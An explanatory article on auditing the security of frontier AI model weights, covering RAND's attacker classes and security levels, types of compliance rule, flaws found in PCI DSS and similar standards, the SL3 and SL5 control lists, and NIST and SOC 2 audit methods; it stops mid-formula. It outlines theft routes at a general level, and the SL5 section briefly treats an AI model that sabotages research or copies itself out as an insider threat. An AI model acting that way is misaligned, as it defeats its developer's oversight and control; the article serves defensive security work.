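# Security audits for frontier AI model weights: checking controls and testing protection

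## Model weights, their possible thieves and the security audit

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer starts with an architecture, the plan of how the model's parts connect, and training adjusts the numbers until the model does well on its training data. The developer stores the weights as files, which take up terabytes for the largest models. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough computing power can run the model.

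A security audit examines how well an organisation protects something, and is usually done by an outsider. For weights, the main concern is confidentiality, which means that nobody should obtain a copy without permission. An auditor can check a developer's safeguards against a list, or have skilled people try to steal the weights. A developer could do well on one and badly on the other.

### What a thief gets

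*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why the weights deserve particular attention. Training a frontier model (one at or near the most capable of its time) takes large amounts of computing power, training data and research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights has to pay to run the model but not to train it. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, and might be able to infer that from the structure of the weights.

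A follow-up paper, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the theft of weights with the theft of an AI company's research know-how. Stolen weights are useful at once, because the thief can run the model, or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a new purpose), without doing any research. A stolen training method is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although such a group could use it on one model after another.

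The developer also cannot take the weights back. Copying leaves the original in place, and the thief can make further copies and pass them on. The developer cannot cancel a file on someone else's computers the way it can cancel a stolen password. Its usual means of controlling customers, such as monitoring requests and closing accounts, work only on systems that it runs itself. Repairing the flaw that let the thief in protects the next model but not the stolen one. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

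The harm may also reach people who have no dealings with the developer. Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their models, but RAND added a public reason, which is that future models may have capabilities that matter for national security. One security team's idiosyncratic view of the danger could then have consequences far beyond its own company. This is the basic case for letting outsiders examine a developer's defences.

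This applies only to closed weights, which the developer keeps private while customers use the model through an interface that returns only its output. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes guarding any one copy against theft pointless. Whether to publish is a separate decision, and RAND advised basing it on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

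Closed weights are also easier to guard than much else in an AI company. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not several terabytes of numbers, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice. Most people who work with a model do not need to read its weights freely, so the developer can put a restrictive interface between them and the files. However, a commercial model has to be online for its customers, which limits how far the developer can isolate it.

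### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- obtaining or misusing existing credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
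- going around that system, for instance through a less protected copy
- AI-specific attacks, such as querying a model until one can reconstruct or imitate it
- reaching data or networks that are hard to reach, for instance by wiretap
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing an agent among the job applicants

RAND found evidence that attackers have used the vast majority of these methods. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others exploit ordinary neglect. The breach of LastPass, a password storage company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software defences can still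 lose its weights to a bribed employee.

Who is attacking determines which of the 38 methods a developer has to worry about. RAND therefore divided attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. RAND then defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. The sizes in the table are rough upper bounds.

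| Attacker class | Size of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2: professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
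| OC4: leading state hacking organisations, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most of these operations |
| OC5: the most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, with access that the state has built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most of these operations |

The class names are only examples, and the description takes precedence where the two conflict. OC3 is the most mixed class. It includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled researchers, who go about a theft quite differently, but RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

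RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop. A system meets SL3 if it can probably defeat a crime syndicate or an insider, whatever equipment and rules it uses to do so. RAND's wording is cautious throughout, especially for the highest level, where it writes only of what one "could plausibly" claim. In 2024, it thought that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

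RAND also published a list of safeguards for each level. It calls these lists benchmarks, meaning estimates of the minimum that a system at that level would need, so having every safeguard on a list doesn't prove that a system has reached the level. Experts first estimated how feasible each attack was for each attacker class, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. RAND then assigned each safeguard to the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it protects against, meaning they scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attack methods scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer worried only about criminals and insiders could leave them aside. RAND adjusted the lists through further rounds of consultation, partly to add overlapping layers of defence in case one failed.

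RAND relied on expert judgement to match each list to its level. It did not build systems to match the lists and then attack them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed more deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 list would be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expected to correct them over time. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a short summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, likewise calls them preliminary systems that "roughly achieve" each level.

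A developer can therefore reach the level without following the list exactly, if it achieves the same goal in a somewhat different way. It can also implement every item and still fall short, because the estimates were wrong or its own systems have a weakness the list does not cover.

### What an audit can establish

A *control* is a single safeguard, such as two-person approval before anyone can copy the weights. In a *conformity audit*, the auditor checks whether the controls on a list exist and operate as written. *Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation meets a named standard, normally based on such an audit. In *self-attestation*, the organisation signs its own statement that it meets the requirements, and there may be no outside check.

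A *staged attack* is an authorised attempt to defeat the defences. The term covers penetration tests, in which specialists look for ways into a system; red-team exercises, in which they imitate a particular kind of adversary; and force-on-force exercises, in which a mock assault team confronts the guards of a physical site. Staged attacks are one source of *demonstrated security*, which is evidence that the defences as a whole stopped, or would stop, an attacker of stated ability.

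An overseer can build a *compliance regime* around any of these. The regime consists of the requirements, checks and penalties the overseer uses to get organisations to adopt safeguards. The overseer can be a government or an industry body. In a separate study of compliance models for AI security, RAND sketched a government-enforced regime for high-risk developers and an industry-led consortium that would certify firms.

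An audit can answer three different questions about a developer's defences:

- Do the rules require the right safeguard?
- Is the safeguard in place and working?
- Do the defences together stop a given attacker?

One control is a limit on who may read the weights, which here means opening the files in a way that would allow copying, not just querying the model. For example, a developer with a thousand employees might have a policy that allows thirty of them to read the weights of its best model.

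Whether thirty is the right limit depends on the attacker. Under RAND's SL1 benchmark, only relevant groups of employees have access, and the system logs which account opened the weights and when. Under SL2, each person also needs a hardware security key, but the whole of the relevant development team may still have access. That is defensible because RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders. At SL3, the expected attackers include disgruntled researchers, and each additional person with access might steal the weights or lose control of their account to an outsider. RAND (2024) listed reducing the number of authorised people among its urgent priorities for frontier developers.

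The experts disagreed sharply about how far to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Restrictive interfaces ease the conflict because they let more people work with the model without being able to copy it. But an auditor who only checks compliance takes the number in the rules as given. If the rules allow three hundred people to have access, the auditor will check against that limit even if it is too high.

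Checking that the limit is in place and working is more routine. The auditor compares the list of thirty approved names with the accounts that the storage system admits. Some of those accounts may belong to people who have left or changed jobs, and some to programs, which a list of employees would not include. The auditor can also try to open the files from an account that lacks permission and check that the log records the refusal.

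Researchers may copy weights to another server to work with them, and a limit on the main store does not protect those copies. RAND's SL2 benchmark therefore covers every copy on the internal network, and requires the developer either to prevent copies that break the rules or to search for them regularly. An auditor who examines only the main store can truthfully report that the limit works there and still miss copies on other servers.

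Suppose the audit finds thirty approved people, thirty accounts, no stray copies and a complete log. A criminal group could still bribe one of the thirty or take control of that person's laptop. It could also look for a flaw in the software that serves the model to customers, which must have access to the weights. The limit on who can read the weights would not have failed in any of these cases, because the attacker would be using permission that the developer meant to grant.

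To find out whether the defences would hold, someone has to specify the kind of attacker and consider the whole route from first entry to a copy outside the company. In a staged attack, testers might start with an ordinary employee's account, or with the cooperation of one of the thirty, and try to carry out a dummy file the same size as the weights. Their result applies only to that starting point and to the skill, time and money they had. If two people fail over a fortnight, that is weak evidence that the defences would stop a hundred specialists working for a year.

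The defences may also hold when the limit on readers has failed. Suppose the developer forgot to close a thirty-first account and the testers find it, but the only connection out of the storage system carries one megabyte per second. Copying out a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days, and the security team might well notice before then. The conformity auditor would rightly record a failed control, even if the testers never got the file out.

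## How security requirements are written

A security requirement can specify a control, such as the limit of thirty accounts that the auditor checked against thirty approved names. It can also specify only a result, such as that no employee be able to leave with a copy of the weights, and let the developer work out how to achieve it. The wording determines what an auditor will be able to check and how much the auditor will have to judge.

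Regulators and industry bodies have made this choice many times for other dangerous or valuable things. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied US compliance regimes for nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, payment cards and government contracting. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and the security profession. They sorted the requirements into four types.

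### Four types of requirement

A *prescriptive requirement* specifies which safeguards an organisation must install and how. An *outcome requirement*, or performance standard, specifies what the organisation must achieve but not how. A *risk-informed requirement* scales the safeguards to the threats an organisation faces and what it has at stake. Many regimes mix these types. For instance, a regulator may use risk to decide which organisations the rules cover, then specify the outcomes those organisations must achieve.

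The table applies each type to the weights of a frontier model. The sample rules are illustrations and come from no actual regime.

| Type | A rule for model weights | What the auditor has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | At most thirty named employees may read the weights, each with a hardware security key | Whether there are thirty or fewer, and whether each has a key |
| Outcome | No single employee can take a copy out of the company | Whether the developer's chosen safeguards achieve this |
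| Risk-informed | The more dangerous the model, the fewer people may read its weights | Whether the developer's estimate of the danger is credible |
| Mixed | Two-person approval is compulsory for every copy; beyond that, the developer must keep any single employee from taking one out | Whether the approval step works, and whether the rest is adequate |

Prescriptive rules suit organisations that resemble one another, or assets that need the same protection wherever they are. The US National Industrial Security Program, for example, sets detailed procedures that private contractors must follow if they handle classified information. A secret document needs the same protection at a small supplier as at a large one, so the government has little reason to let each firm devise its own procedures.

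Outcome rules require more work at the start. The organisation usually has to assess its weaknesses, then write a security plan that lists its chosen safeguards and explains why they meet the objective. A regulator or outside assessor reviews the plan. The organisation then records its progress, measures whether the safeguards work and revises the plan as threats change. Risk-informed rules also require the organisation to assess threats regularly.

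All this takes a competent security team, which some organisations lack. Smaller health care providers, for example, reported difficulty with the risk assessments required by HIPAA, the US law on health records. This is less of a concern for frontier developers, many of which have large budgets and strong technical staff.

### A rulebook for card payments and one for chemical plants

PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, is mostly prescriptive. Visa led the work on the first version in 2004, and in 2006 five card companies formed the council that now maintains it. It applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data. The standard groups 12 main requirements under six goals and divides each requirement into many smaller instructions. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues counted 851 separate controls in the 2016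 version, including controls on network access, mapping where card data flows, and testing whether the safeguards work.

The council can go into this much detail because shops, payment processors and banks handle similar data. It still lets an organisation that has trouble implementing a requirement as written use a different safeguard, provided the organisation can demonstrate that the alternative achieves the same security objective. For that requirement, the auditor has to judge the outcome and decide whether the substitute is good enough.

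The US Department of Homeland Security's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) set security outcomes. The programme applied only to sites that held certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. Sites that the department designated as high-risk had to meet 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing their computer systems. Each site's managers chose the measures, wrote them into a security plan and submitted it for review.

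Mitch and colleagues give an example of why this freedom can be useful. Requiring a fence makes sense for a chemical works on its own plot, but a university may keep dangerous research chemicals in one building on an open campus. Good access control at that building would probably protect the chemicals better than a fence around a large part of the campus, and an outcome rule lets the university choose it. Frontier developers differ in similar ways. One may train models in its own data centre while another rents computing from a cloud provider, so a rule about who may enter the server hall would have to bind the developer in the first case and the cloud provider in the second.

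The legal authority for CFATS expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the standards. The lapse isn't evidence of how well or badly they worked. Such a lapse probably weakens outcome rules more than a fixed list of requirements, because regulators decided how much protection was enough when they reviewed each site's plan. A private auditor can still check whether a site has a fence of a given height, but without a regulator to approve the plan, the site's managers largely decide what a duty to deter theft requires.

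### Box-ticking and the alternative

Critics of prescriptive rules usually complain that organisations do no more than the rules require. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that firms under such regimes may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure because they have completed the steps. Other interviewees found fixed rules too rigid for the variety of real workplaces.

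The law can reinforce the habit. In 2018, Ohio passed a Data Protection Act that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls. One accepted source of these controls is the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software UnStandards*, reports that commentators have begun to see NIST standards as a simple way to satisfy a legal duty of reasonable care. The Ohio law therefore gives firms a good reason to implement the listed controls, but no reason to add protection beyond them.

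The case for fixed rules is that people can understand and enforce them. A security manager who worked with the rules for classified information told Mitch and colleagues that the rules were easier to comply with because they were unambiguous. Two auditors with the same precise rule should reach the same finding, and a company that contests a penalty has little room to argue about what the rule meant. Common requirements can also ease competitive pressure among AI companies, because a company is more willing to spend on security if it trusts that its rivals must do the same. Even a company that does no more than the rules require will have installed the controls they specify.

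Outcome rules encourage a company to think about its own situation and let it adopt a new or cheaper safeguard without waiting for the rules to be revised. Their weakness is that the auditor has to decide what is enough, and as Mitch and colleagues point out, that judgment is subjective. Some companies will use the freedom to spend too little on security. The overseer can guard against this by reviewing every plan, but this takes skilled reviewers and becomes harder as the number of companies grows.

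The number of plans is a smaller obstacle for model weights than it was for chemical plants, because there are few frontier developers. Finding people who can judge the plans may be harder. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 could not agree on what would stop the most capable states from stealing weights, and a reviewer would have to decide this.

Mitch and colleagues compare the designs of the rules and what experienced people think of them. They do not conclude that one type of rule protects better than another, because there was too little public data on the security performance of organisations under these regimes. The arguments above rest on the same kind of evidence.

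Both types of rule also go out of date, so an overseer that writes rules as outcomes still has revisions to make. Mitch and colleagues recount that in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined the cybersecurity side of CFATS. It found that the department had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some sites no longer found the guidance relevant. Chemical plants still needed to secure their computers, so the required outcome had hardly aged, but the advice on how to achieve it had. A site that has to write its own plan depends heavily on such advice.

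A year earlier, the same office had examined the electricity sector, where an industry body drafts cybersecurity standards and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. The office found that the standards did not fully address a leading standards organisation's best practices. Mitch and colleagues interpret the two findings as a trade-off between government-written rules, which may be slow to change, and industry-written rules, which may require too little.

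### What remains after perfect compliance

Stevens and colleagues asked what security problems an organisation would still have if it followed a security standard to the letter. Their study examined the standards themselves, whereas people who complain about box-ticking mostly blame the organisation.

They chose three US documents: PCI DSS, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Publication 1075 and CIP 007-6. Publication 1075 protects federal tax information held by other government agencies. CIP 007-6 is one of the electricity standards and covers areas such as software updates, passwords and event logs.

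Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, did the work between October 2017 and September 2018. All six first read the tax rules line by line and independently recorded every phrase that could lead to an insecure practice. They then compared notes and kept only the issues everyone agreed on. Their agreement before comparing notes was high (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.815, and anything above 0.8 counts as high), so they split into smaller groups for the other two standards. They rated the risk of each issue by combining estimates of how often the problem would occur and how much damage it would do.

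| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Electricity (CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The three standards had 148 issues in total, of which 28 carried a high or extremely high risk. The researchers considered the electricity standard the strongest of the three. It has the fewest issues, but it is also by far the shortest. It has about one issue for every four controls, similar to the tax rules, while PCI DSS has about one for every 18.

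Some of the rules led directly to a weakness. The tax rules required people to change their passwords at set intervals, although earlier research had shown that this encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. An agency without the rule might have chosen a better password policy. The tax rules also let technicians restore a system from a backup after a break-in without checking the backup first, which could restore the intruder's access. PCI DSS covered only the part of the network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security at all on neighbouring machines, where a thief could begin an attack.

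The researchers classified 100 of the 148 issues as cases where the rule left something out or was vague. PCI DSS required companies to correct the flaws that a penetration test found, but it set no deadline and did not make anyone responsible. The tax rules called for a review of access policies after any "significant change", which a reviewer could avoid by deciding that no change was significant. A third of the issues in the electricity standard involved phrases such as "when feasible".

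This weakens the argument for prescriptive rules, at least as people have written them. Their main attraction is clarity, but most of the faults here came from rules that were unclear or incomplete. More detail would fix many of these faults, but detail also causes problems. PCI DSS restricted CGI scripts, one kind of web program, from privileged access to card data, when many other kinds of program on a modern system could reach the same data. Another part of the standard required extra checks from auditors only if a company had installed a certain monitoring tool, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing it. The researchers rated this as a low risk, but it gave companies a reason not to install the tool.

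To test their findings, the researchers recruited four experts: two compliance officials at New York City's cybersecurity agency, a specialist from a member organisation of the card industry's council, and a co-author of the electricity standards. Between them, the experts assessed 49 issues, a selection weighted towards the most serious. They confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its consequences in practice. They thought another 10 plausible and rejected three. All four had also seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, although bodies such as NIST insist that this was never their purpose.

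The totals combine sectors with very different results. The experts on tax and card data confirmed 35 of their 40 issues. The electricity expert, who had helped to write the rules, confirmed one of nine, called seven plausible and rejected one. He explained that other standards in the same family fill some of the gaps in CIP 007-6, which the researchers had read on its own. His objection is fair and applies to any study of a single document.

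The two rejections from New York are a bigger problem for the standard than they look. The officials dismissed one worry, about the names of a taxpayer's relatives, because their agency always encrypts whole tax records. The tax rules do not require this, so another agency might not do it and could still have the problem. Exceeding the rules seems to be common, since *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organisations that add their own security measures to fill actual or perceived gaps in compliance standards.

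The study by Stevens and colleagues is limited as evidence about protection. The researchers did not count breaches, and they estimated the levels of risk. The tax and electricity experts thought the problems were less likely to occur than the researchers did, while the card expert thought they were more severe. The researchers also did not compare these organisations with others that follow no standard, so the standards may well do a great deal of good. The study supports a narrower claim, that an organisation can comply fully with a standard and still have serious weaknesses.

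They then tried to get the faults corrected but found no clear channel for reporting them. They contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automated replies. The card industry's council was more responsive and extended the next version of PCI DSS to the whole network. A list of controls for model weights will also contain mistakes, and correcting them will depend largely on whether the list's owner welcomes reports of them.

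### RAND's list for Security Level 3

An auditor could now begin to use two such lists. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposes 262 controls to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. It appeared in August 2026, two years after the report that introduced the security levels. Developers are meant to be able to implement the controls step by step within six to 12 months.

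RAND's researchers adapted the controls from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many of its entries contain blanks. One requires an organisation to install access control vestibules (small lobbies with two interlocking doors) at locations the organisation defines, and another requires it to review its list of authorised software at a frequency it defines. A standard can fill in these blanks, which makes the rules prescriptive. Otherwise, each organisation fills them in itself, and an auditor can check only whether it did what it decided. A total such as 262 controls is therefore a poor measure of how strict a list is.

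The case for the SL3 list rests on its coverage of attack vectors. According to RAND, the controls address 31 highly feasible vectors, close to the 30 rated as within reach of attackers up to OC3 in the 2024 report. There are more than eight controls per vector on average, although a single control can help against several vectors.

A related RAND document gives a small example of how to get from a threat to a control. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers steps for reducing the most relevant risks to an AI system and is not meant to replace compliance frameworks. Its table of controls for model weights includes two safeguards against theft. The first is to encrypt the weights and restrict access to authorised people, and the second is to base that access on a person's role and privileges. These safeguards hinder a thief who has no permission,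 but they do little to stop a bribed engineer whose role includes reading the weights. Stopping the engineer requires further controls on hiring, supervision and how much data can leave the building, which is one reason why a list that covers insider threats becomes so long.

Building a list of controls to cover possible attacks is reasonable and makes gaps easier to spot, but a control can address an attack without stopping it. RAND submits all its research reports to peer review, which should catch obvious omissions. Its summary of the SL3 framework reports no trial in which skilled attackers tried to breach a system built to the list, and mentions no requirement that developers arrange one. When RAND published the 2024 report, it urged AI companies to hold red-team exercises with outside testers. Such an exercise, with testers simulating the capabilities of a crime syndicate or a disgruntled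 researcher, would test SL3 more directly than counting installed controls.

### A first draft for Security Level 5

The highest level also has a draft standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants frontier AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to protect their systems against the most capable states within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) present version 0.1 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and label it a preliminary draft.

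The SL5 draft contains 43 controls in ten families, counting NIST's enhancements of a control separately, along with a set of requirements for buildings. RAND has 262 for a lower level, but the two numbers are not comparable because the draft covers only things that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specialised chips and a vetted workforce. The draft is an overlay on the NIST catalogue, which means that it reproduces NIST's controls, adds guidance, and in places fills in details that NIST leaves blank. The authors expect SL5 to need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines too, and plan to map these in later versions.

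The central idea is to isolate the most sensitive systems. A developer would do its SL5 work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, *weight enclaves* would hold the models and the machines that need direct access to their weights. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only software the developer has tested and signed. The rooms would follow the US intelligence community's construction rules for facilities that handle its most sensitive secrets, with shielding against radio emissions and no wireless devices.

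Some of the requirements are as prescriptive as anything in PCI DSS. NIST's control on vestibules leaves a blank for their locations, which one requirement fills with every entrance and exit of the secure area. Another requires data exchanged between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

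The requirements for the main defence against copying leave more to the developer. NIST's control requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving without permission. Thiergart and colleagues add that hardware must limit how fast data can flow out of an enclave, so that even an unnoticed theft would take too long to be worthwhile. They let the developer set the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects.

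Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. To make a theft over the network take at least a year, the developer has to limit outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes per second. If it considers a month long enough, it can allow about twelve times that rate. An auditor can measure the rate, but would have to judge whether a month is acceptable. The authors list the right thresholds among their open questions. They also note that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the output the enclave has to send, and that a developer would need other controls if this stopped being true.

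An example threat shows how the draft's controls are meant to work together. Suppose a foreign intelligence service tries to recruit an engineer who handles the weights.

- **Screening (PS-3).** Before getting access, the engineer fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the two most sensitive of five tiers, the company also interviews the candidate and references. It repeats the screening every 13 months for the top tier.
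- **Insider threat programme (PM-12).** The company monitors the top tier intensively and can suspend an engineer's access if warning signs appear.
- **Physical access (PE-2(3)).** Only people in the top tier may enter the secure area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- **Dual authorisation (AC-3(2)).** The developer decides which sensitive actions need the approval of two people. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must belong to the top tier.
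- **Outgoing data (SC-7(10)).** If all of this fails, the limit on the outgoing flow still slows a theft over the network.

This is a more convincing answer to bribery than encryption and access roles alone, but two recruits working together could satisfy the two-person rules. The draft repeats NIST's suggestion that organisations rotate these duties to make collusion harder. Much then depends on screening, which the authors doubt is good enough. A private company can use only sources lawfully open to it, and they ask whether any company can vet people well enough against such adversaries without government help. They also regard an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider. Many of the same defences would apply, but this version has no measures specific to that case.

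The evidence that the draft would reach SL5 is expert judgement. The task force held workshops and ran research programmes over nine months. Its technical group has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with the caveat that being named does not imply endorsement.

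Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available methods for detecting malicious content in training data are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. The AI chips on the market lack some of the protections the draft requires, so a full trial of the design would be difficult at present.

The draft requires tests of some parts of the defences. A developer has to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, for example to confirm that the host computer cannot read a chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. NIST's control on outgoing data also calls for exfiltration tests, in which someone tries to get information out. Both NIST and the draft leave the frequency of these tests blank, so the developer chooses it. None of the 43 controls requires a penetration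 test or red-team exercise against the defences as a whole, although the planned baselines may add this requirement.

The draft also does not settle who should confirm that a developer has met its requirements. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the secure buildings, in place of the government official who would normally do so. The draft lists as an open question whether this kind of self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

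## How auditors check controls and what their samples can show

To confirm that a developer meets its requirements, an outside auditor or the developer's own security officer has to gather evidence about each control. NIST publishes a guide to doing this, SP 800-53A, as a companion to the catalogue of controls that both the SL3 and SL5 lists draw on. When it released the guide's fifth revision, NIST (2022) said the aim was to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the procedures for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information.

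### The steps of a conformity audit

An audit starts with its scope, meaning the systems, sites and period the auditor will examine. Under the procedures in Ross and Pillitteri, the scope depends on the organisation's security plan, which describes the system and its safeguards. The auditor then writes an assessment plan, which lists the controls and how to check each one. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, applies a NIST control to this step. Its *Rev5 Control Guidance* requires an official to approve the plan before the work begins.

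Each requirement has to become something an auditor can find true or false. Ross and Pillitteri give the example of a rule on privileged accounts, which have powers that ordinary accounts lack. They split it into three statements:

- The organisation has defined who may hold a privileged account.
- Only those people hold one.
- They use an ordinary account for work that does not involve security.

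A developer could treat permission to read the weights the same way, although under the first statement the developer decides how many people to include.

Auditors gather evidence in three ways. The table shows how each applies to a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Method | What the auditor does | For two-person approval |
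|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads documents and inspects settings or activities | Read the policy, the list of approvers and a selection of past requests |
| Interview | Talks to the people involved | Ask engineers how they get an urgent copy when the second approver is away |
| Test | Operates a safeguard under set conditions and compares the result with what should happen | Submit a request with one approval and see whether the system refuses it |

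The methods work best together. An engineer might mention an undocumented emergency procedure, which the auditor can then test. This test covers a single safeguard, so it is still much narrower than a staged attack.

Auditors also have to decide how thorough to be. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for older editions of the procedures, describes three levels. At the basic level, the auditor reads documents for required content and obvious errors, and checks a representative sample of items. At the focused level, the auditor examines the control in more depth and adds particular items that matter to the result. At the comprehensive level, the auditor does a thorough analysis and checks a "sufficiently large" sample. NIST does not attach numbers to these levels, and Ross and Pillitteri don't expect any set number of methods or items. One auditor might therefore pass a control after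 reading the policy, while another might pass it only after trying to violate the policy.

For each statement, the auditor records a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" can mean that the control failed or that the auditor could not get enough information to decide. Commercial auditors call an item that fails a test an *exception*. The auditor then writes a report, which under FedRAMP goes to the programme and to the agencies that use the service. At the next audit, someone should check that the organisation has fixed the earlier problems.

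### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

Many technology companies show customers a SOC 2 report, one of the System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accountant examines the company's controls against a set of security criteria. The company can add criteria for other areas, such as confidentiality.

A Type 1 report covers a single date. The accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout. It also describes the accountant's tests and their results.

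If engineers skipped the second approval during one busy week in August, a Type 1 report dated 31 March would not reveal it. Even a randomly chosen date would fall in that week only about 2% of the time. For a Type 2 report covering the whole year, the accountant can select from all copy requests made in that period, including those in August.

A Type 2 report can list exceptions and still carry a favourable opinion, if the accountant concludes that the controls as a whole met the criteria. Anyone relying on the report to judge whether weights are safe should therefore read the test results as well as the opinion. The description of the system is also worth reading, because the company writes it.

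### Weights outside the scope

A developer could obtain a good Type 2 report on the service it sells, which might cover the website, the customer accounts and the servers that run the model. But the weights also sit on the machines that trained the model, and there may be more copies in backups and in storage for *checkpoints*, which are copies saved at intervals during training. The final checkpoint would be as useful to a thief as the copy that serves customers. If the system description leaves out these other locations, the auditor has no reason to check them.

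In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asks auditors who review a SOC 2 Type 2 or similar report to confirm that its scope includes the training environments, the data pipelines and the systems that deploy the model. For its control on secure development, it also asks auditors to obtain a complete inventory of models and compare it with training logs and deployment systems before they choose a sample. A training run that appears in the logs but has no matching model in the inventory may have produced weights that nobody has listed.

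NIST advises auditors to start with controls whose results they will need for later checks, so an auditor should establish where the weights are before testing who can read them. One of the NIST controls that FedRAMP applies requires an organisation to document where specified information is stored and processed, who has access to it, and any change of location. Applied to weights, this control would give the auditor a record of the known copies to compare with the audit's scope.

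Suppliers can create another gap. A SOC 2 report may exclude controls run by a cloud provider, so readers must consult the provider's own report. If a developer rents its training machines, somebody has to check that the two reports together cover every relevant system. Otherwise, each company may assume that the other's report covers a particular system.

Government auditors can also set the scope too narrowly. Mitch and colleagues report that in 2024 the US health department's inspector general reviewed the department's HIPAA audits and found their scope too narrow to assess effectively how well organisations protected electronic health information.

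### What a clean sample shows

Even with the right scope, an auditor may not have time to check everything. Suppose 1,000 accounts can log in to the systems that hold the weights, and the auditor tests 25 of them at random. If a share p of a large population is faulty, each account drawn has a probability of 1 − p of being sound. The probability that a sample of n accounts contains no faults at all is therefore:

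(1 − p)^n

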